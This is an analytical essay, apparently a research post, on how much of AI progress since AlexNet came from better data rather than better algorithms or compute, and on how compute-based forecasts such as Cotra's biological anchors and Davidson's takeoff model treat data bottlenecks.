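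The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Under the standard schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the size of the training adjustments. A smoother schedule often made them two to four times more efficient by this measure without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

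The amount of compute that newer methods appear to save also depends on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so the saving looks moderate, but it may never reach a hard target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the methods of 2012 with 1.28 million images cannot exceed 85.6% with any amount of compute, because the data factor is 0.856. Measured against a target of 88%, later methods would therefore have saved an infinite amount of compute. In the same model, the compute requirement halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60%, every 5.4 months for 84%, and in less than a month for 88%.

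Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they used a low target, AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu give this top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, but that is AlexNet's error rate. For an accuracy near the correct 63%, their model gives a halving time of about 7.6 months, so the target explains little of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found nearly the same rate of progress for a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, with a 10-fold reduction in compute over four years. A better reason not to see a conflict is that Erdil and Besiroglu's wide confidence interval includes 16 months.

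Neither study measures the progress from earlier systems to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown point out that no earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, and that scaling one up until it did might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suspect that such first achievements account for more algorithmic progress than the 44-fold reduction in compute that followed. Fisher vector systems gained so little accuracy from longer training that perhaps no amount of compute would have brought them to AlexNet's level.

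### Better data and larger scale as hidden causes

Later work has questioned whether such estimates measure better algorithms. Most of it concerns language models but uses closely related methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to more than 200 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

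Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this result may be badly biased. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods need less data, the largest datasets will tend to belong to those with worse methods, and a fit across laboratories will underestimate how useful data is. For the language models, the fitted exponent for data was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in controlled experiments. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so as a first approximation the estimate would be nine times too high.

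Whitfill adds that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate came out at 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Still, image recognition has a similar discrepancy, and the worse labels in the largest collections are an obvious possible cause. Anson Ho, who worked on the language model estimate, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection is potentially devastating.

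A second criticism is that better data can be counted as better algorithms, because the year terms include any improvement over time that the number of examples doesn't capture. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that better datasets have had far more effect on recent language models than most changes to the algorithms.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this with a larger version of the two-by-two table. They took seven published recipes for building a language model and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Measured separately, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

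Patel's group found little interaction between data and recipe, because adding the effect of one to the effect of the other explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Yet their savings in compute don't multiply. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying their separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Whether data and recipe interact, and how much of the gain is due to each, therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in test scores or compute. The models were also very small by the standards of 2026, and Patel's group suspects that careful selection of data matters less for large ones.

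This criticism has less force for image recognition up to about 2016. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same labelled photographs, so better data cannot explain the difference between them. The same is true of the networks that Hernandez and Brown compared. Better data could explain part of the later gains, since JFT-3B gave better results than JFT-300M even before any image had been repeated in training.

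The third problem is that a new method may save much more compute at a large scale than at a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older type that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

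Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and account for a total 3,360-fold saving in computing. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data make up 88% of that saving in logarithmic terms, and the benefits of both grow with scale. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together saved less than 10-fold. They extrapolated a very long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters, and did not experiment with different datasets.

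If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. In one of their examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress on the assumption that methods help equally at every scale, but leaves testing that assumption to future work because suitable data is lacking.

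*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading, in which researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected to use more compute. Data may have had a similar effect in image recognition, since designers chose networks by how well they performed on ImageNet. Some of the gain that Erdil and Besiroglu credit to better methods may therefore be an indirect effect of the dataset.

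### An estimate for the 2012 gap

None of these models covers the change from Fisher vectors to AlexNet, so the estimate must use the learning curves of the two methods. With 1.2 million images, AlexNet led the best Fisher vector system by 8.5 points of top-5 accuracy. A natural size for comparison is about 120,000 images, close to the size of the largest earlier collection. The table shows AlexNet's estimated lead at that size. The estimates use four rates for the Fisher vector and two curves for AlexNet, one from ImageNet subsets, extended slightly downwards, and one from the power law for top-5 error.

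| Fisher vector's loss per halving of the dataset | AlexNet's lead, subset curve | AlexNet's lead, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −11 points | −23 points |
| 4 points | −1 point | −14 points |
| 6 points | 5 points | −7 points |
| 8 points | 12 points | 0 points |

If the Fisher vector lost between 1 and 4 points per halving, the whole lead was a data effect on either curve. If it lost 6 points, AlexNet is still 5 points ahead on the subset curve, so the data effect is about 40% of the lead. On that curve, the data effect falls to zero only if the Fisher vector lost 7 points or more. Fisher vectors had changed that quickly only on small collections, and much more slowly on the Flickr photographs. The data effect is therefore reasonably put at 40% to 100% of the lead, with 100% most likely.

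With the subset curve and a loss of 4 points per halving, the four accuracies resemble those of the invented example.

| Top-5 accuracy | 120,000 images | 1.2 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 61.2% | 74.5% |
| AlexNet | 59.9% | 83.0% |

The total gain is 21.8 points. Data contributes 13.3 points if it changes first and 23.1 if it changes second, so its Shapley share is the average, 18.2 points, or 83% of the gain. The remaining 17% belongs to AlexNet's method and its extra computation together, because no experiment separates them at both dataset sizes.

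These figures depend heavily on the size of the smaller dataset. With 600,000 images instead of 120,000, AlexNet's lead would shrink by only 0.6 to 3.6 points, based on the subset curve and a Fisher vector loss of 1 to 4 points. Like the crossover estimates, these figures also mix top-1 losses with a top-5 lead and keep AlexNet's design fixed. With a network better suited to 120,000 images, the data effect would be smaller.

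## What forecasts based only on compute leave out

In 2009, a forecaster who knew how much computation AlexNet would take could have predicted its date quite well, but only because Fei-Fei Li's group was already labelling ImageNet. Without those labels, the same forecast would probably have been two or three years too early. Some influential forecasts of advanced AI similarly estimate how much training compute a capability requires and when someone will be able to afford it, and assume that the data will be available.

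### How two forecasting models treat data

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. Most of her scenarios use the formula

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵃ.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is a second of activity at human speed. P is its number of parameters. K and a are constants based on theory and earlier experiments, and K × Pᵃ gives the number of data points the model needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds a model must act before anyone can tell how well it did. The horizon may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, and years for a skill whose results take that long to appear.

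One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes at least 3 billion parameters, 100 billion operations per subjective second and an hour of play per data point. With K at 1,700 and a at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she prices at $200 million. That is more than seven million years of play, which might be possible because a computer can run games by itself. But the result would be the same if each data point were an hour of surgery, and nobody could collect 65 billion hours of surgery.

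The need for data greatly affects the estimate. Cotra's median requirement is about 10³¹ operations if the horizon is seconds or minutes, and about 10³⁸ if it is around a year. But the estimate leaves out whether anyone will have the data by the time they can afford the compute.

Cotra doesn't claim that they will. She suggests that models were poor at learning new skills because they were too small and their horizons too short, but only on the condition that training data is not a bottleneck. Elsewhere in her report, she discusses data and environments (settings in which a program acts and gets feedback) as possible bottlenecks. She concedes that the probabilities should strictly be somewhat lower in case these are not ready in time. Holden Karnofsky writes on the blog Cold Takes that the framework "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker, which he says it probably isn't. According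 to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra also reserves 10% of her probability for the case that all her scenarios greatly underestimate the compute required. A severe shortage of data could fall under that 10%, but so could many other problems.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy builds on Cotra's estimates to ask how quickly AI might go from performing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Its central quantity is

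effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent,

where software stands for the quality of the training algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that the full range of tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first fifth, and in the median simulation the transition takes about three years. The report lists among its limitations that it models software and compute "but not data/environments". Davidson thinks that including them could make the transition slower or faster, depending on how quickly people can produce more data. He proposes that a fuller model might measure a "FLOP-data gap", which either more compute or better data could close. He also notes that high-quality data, unlike compute, was not already doubling every one to three years. His final estimate is about 30% longer than the simulation's, partly to allow for work such as gathering data.

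Leaving out data is a bigger problem for Davidson's question than for Cotra's. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so waiting three years for data would delay a capability as much as a 30-fold increase in its compute requirement. Cotra's medians differ by a factor of ten million, so an error of that size would be small by comparison. But a three-year wait in the middle of Davidson's transition would double its length. The small share that Epoch AI gives to data in image recognition after 2012, about 10%, does not justify leaving data out, because it covers only what datasets larger than ImageNet added.

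Forecasts based only on compute can also be too cautious because they leave out improvements in data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on operations per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the 30% they forecast. Some of that progress probably came from better data. In experiments by Dwarkesh Patel's group, six years of progress in text collections saved more compute than six years of progress in training recipes.

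### The forecast from 2009

Suppose the forecaster knows that AlexNet will take 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train but has never heard of ImageNet. At the rate of progress that Cireşan and colleagues estimated, hardware for the price of AlexNet's two graphics cards would have taken three to seven weeks to train it in 2009 and five to six days in 2012. The forecaster would conclude, roughly correctly, that a patient group could train such a network in 2009 and that most groups could do so by 2012. The software also existed by 2009, when Hinton's group used NVIDIA's CUDA to train a network for speech recognition. The forecast would still have taken some confidence. According to Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked that year and then fell for three years.

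A forecast based only on the number of operations leaves out how many labelled photographs the network needs. AlexNet could have been trained with the same number of operations on just 10,000 photographs, each shown thousands of times, but it would then very probably have lost to a Fisher vector system.

If a capability requires both inputs, its earliest date is

date = max(date of sufficient compute, date of sufficient data),

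plus the time it takes someone to combine them. A compute-only forecast is therefore too early by however long the data arrives after the compute. The table takes 2012 as the compute date and gives three ways in which the labels might have arrived.

| Source of labels | Year available | Forecast too early by |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as it happened | 2010 | 0 years |
| A similar project that starts in 2012 and takes two to three years | 2014 to 2015 | 2 to 3 years |
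| No labelling project, so networks learn from captions | 2021 | about 9 years |

The last row, which uses the date of CLIP and ALIGN, is close to an upper limit. Somebody would almost certainly have labelled a few hundred thousand photographs before 2021, because Zhu and colleagues found that paid workers could draw boxes on 10,000 images in less than an hour. But CLIP's designers benefited from a decade of testing on ImageNet, so captions might have taken even longer to become useful without it. The middle row seems most likely.

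The error also depends on how long a training run the forecaster would accept. Training AlexNet in 2007 would have taken two to six months, so a forecaster who thought that reasonable would have predicted it for that year, five years too early and three years before the contest released its labels.

A general formula for data would not have solved the problem. For a network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters, the constants in Cotra's video game example give 2.8 billion data points, about 25 times the number of images AlexNet processed in training, counting repeats. Using that figure, the forecaster would have overestimated the compute 25-fold and predicted a date between 2017 and 2019. Cotra did not propose those constants for image classifiers, so this example does not test her report, but it illustrates how inaccurate a rule drawn from other tasks can be for a particular one.

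### Whether computing power brings the data with it

The argument that compute-only forecasts miss an effect of data has three premises: AlexNet's advantage required some minimum number of labels, growth in computing power did not supply those labels, and future capabilities may have similar requirements.

The evidence for a threshold is the estimate that a network of AlexNet's type overtook the Fisher vector at a few hundred thousand images. This may have been a threshold only for the methods of 2012, because Inception-v4 beat the Fisher vector with 7,700 photographs and no pre-training. A model like Davidson's might count such an advance as better software. But Inception-v4 came years later, and its designers had used ImageNet to choose among designs. To predict the date of a capability, a forecaster has to know what the methods available at that date require. Data requirements fall over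 time, as compute requirements do, so a forecast should not treat either as fixed.

Labels less clearly follow from computing power, since anyone with money can buy them. ImageNet's were fairly cheap. About one search result in ten showed the right thing, and Understanding AI reports that three people looked at each image in the final collection. If three people also looked at every rejected candidate, at two images a second, 14 million accepted images would take about 58,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $2 to $10 an hour, that is $120,000 to $580,000. The contest's 1.28 million images would cost between $11,000 and $53,000. These sums leave out the researchers' own time and the extra votes on difficult categories, but a large company could easily have afforded them.

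Yet no company did, and Li wrote that her lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". She had checked the 9,000 images of Caltech 101 herself over a few months, and for ImageNet she first planned to hire dozens of Princeton undergraduates. She and Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, then about two years old, cut that to two years. The labels depended on an online labour market, on image search engines and on a researcher who was willing to pay before there was any clear benefit. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said later. Money can buy data quickly once people know what to buy, so the objection is weak for 2009 and much stronger now that AI companies are looking for data to buy.

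Data may also be a by-product of other services. Flickr's captions, Google's search records and Instagram's hashtags all existed before anyone trained a large network on them. For the forecaster of 2009, though, they would have been a poor replacement for ImageNet's labels. Even with tens of millions of photographs, AlexNet did far worse on ImageNet's categories when it was trained on Flickr's words instead of ImageNet's labels. Users record what they want to share or find, which is often not what a system needs to learn. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, raises a further difficulty for self-driving cars. The cars have to drive in real conditions before anyone can learn from their failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

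Finally, computers can generate data. Cireşan's group kept making new digits by distorting old ones. Cotra reports that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. The discussion of *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* includes the objection that compute is data in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. By this account, datasets such as ImageNet sometimes make better performance possible, but researchers always have other datasets they have not yet solved. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not complete even one pass through its training text.

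This is right about games, where a program can use the rules to determine who won. It is wrong where no program can produce realistic examples or check an answer. In 2009, for example, no program could generate a convincing photograph of a Burmese cat. A field can also have plenty of unsolved datasets and still lack the one it needs. Vision researchers had not solved PASCAL in 2009, but it was too small to show what a deep network could do.

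### Whether datasets set the pace of breakthroughs

Some writers go further and argue that new datasets usually determine when breakthroughs happen. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
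| Deep Blue's chess victory | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | 0 years |
| Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's object classification | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

Wissner-Gross found that when AI breakthroughs occurred, the algorithms behind them were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. He infers that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that deliberately building them could speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

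The table dates algorithms and datasets differently. It dates each algorithm from its earliest form, although the systems used variants. It dates Watson's documents from their last update, although they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Counting from 2001 would by itself raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the breakthrough, which may only mean that a company could get data quickly when it wanted to.

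GoogLeNet is a particularly bad example of a dataset determining when a breakthrough happens. AlexNet had trained on the same photographs two years earlier and made more than twice as many errors, so something other than the dataset must explain why the improvement came in 2014. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games in a simulator, so a faster computer can generate more training data.

The list also has no column for hardware. Processors improve every year, so the hardware behind almost any advance will be only a year or two old, and the same reasoning would make hardware the limiting factor. All six cases are successes, so the list leaves out datasets that led to nothing. It also leaves out the handwritten digits, which were more than ten years old when graphics processors brought a new record in 2010. A fairer test would follow datasets from their release and count how many led to a breakthrough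 within three years.

Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardised human exams within a few years, given the right training data. Language models did learn to pass such exams, and they needed enormous text collections to do so. But they also used the Transformer, a network Google published in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2016.

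Jack Morris makes a similar case for language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), where he attributes four big breakthroughs to four new sources of data. AlexNet and ImageNet fit this well, but the Transformer fits less well, because the web had been full of text for years, and Gundlach and colleagues found that an older network needed up to 29 times as much compute to match it. Every trained system has some source of data, so anyone who looks back at a breakthrough will find one. ImageNet is stronger evidence than most of these cases because researchers have varied the number of its images and measured the effect.

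### Data limits in language models

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the term for size is 0.05 and the term for data is 0.25. Even an infinitely large network trained on the same text would therefore have lowered the loss by only 0.05. With about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on almost five times as much text. Its term for size is 0.08 and its term for data is 0.16, and it was the better model. The blogger nostalgebraist concluded that data had become the active constraint on language models.

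This meant that more text would have helped more than more parameters, but it did not yet mean that the text was unavailable. Laboratories had used their compute to train large networks rather than to train for longer, much as the Toronto group had left most of ImageNet unused. The post also raised the question of how much more text could be found, which has since become pressing.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It argues that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, though new methods, including reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. It separates quantity and quality from coverage, which is whether the data includes any examples of a given skill. ImageNet improved all three, with more images, more reliable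 labels and thousands of new categories. Language models have plenty of computer code to learn from but few records of how a good researcher decides what to try next.

Companies now buy or generate data that they cannot find. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. By some guesses, they also use 20% of their compute to generate data. If data required only money, forecasts based only on compute would lose little accuracy by ignoring it, because diverting a fifth of the compute from training would delay a capability by only about two months at the growth rate in Davidson's simplest calculation.

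Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can write and attempt many mathematics problems, then train on the correct solutions. Other skills need environments that people design. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these environments for AI developers, as saying that human expertise is the main limit. For example, to teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs expert attackers, and few are available to hire. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) expected AI to help people build environments but to struggle to build good ones with little human help. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

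*Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* warns against extrapolating the trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It argues that the trend combines several separate sources of improvement and that examples of long tasks will run short. No such shortage has stopped progress on software tasks so far, but software would probably be the last field to show one, because a computer can often check the result.

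The main disagreement about the future is whether AI will come to need much less data. Forethought expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. A trained network usually transfers badly to a new task, but a learning algorithm can transfer well, as when the same one mastered both chess and Go. Data shortages would slow progress without stopping it. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and shortages make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

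Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies in Transformer that AI research depends on skills nobody has recorded, from judging experiments to making chips. Even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more delay while researchers learned to use the material. He thinks these delays could add several years.

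After AlexNet showed how useful labels were, the largest training sets grew from about a million images to 300 million within five years, so a known data shortage can end quickly. But collecting ImageNet took over two years of deliberate work, which began five years before AlexNet's result justified it.

A forecaster can allow for this by estimating a separate limit for each input. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* does this by calculating how large a training run electricity, chips, data and other constraints would each permit. That is practical for the quantity of text, because one can estimate how many words exist, but the data's coverage is much harder to forecast. In 2009, only someone who already expected a network to make good use of a million labelled photographs would have listed them as the missing input.
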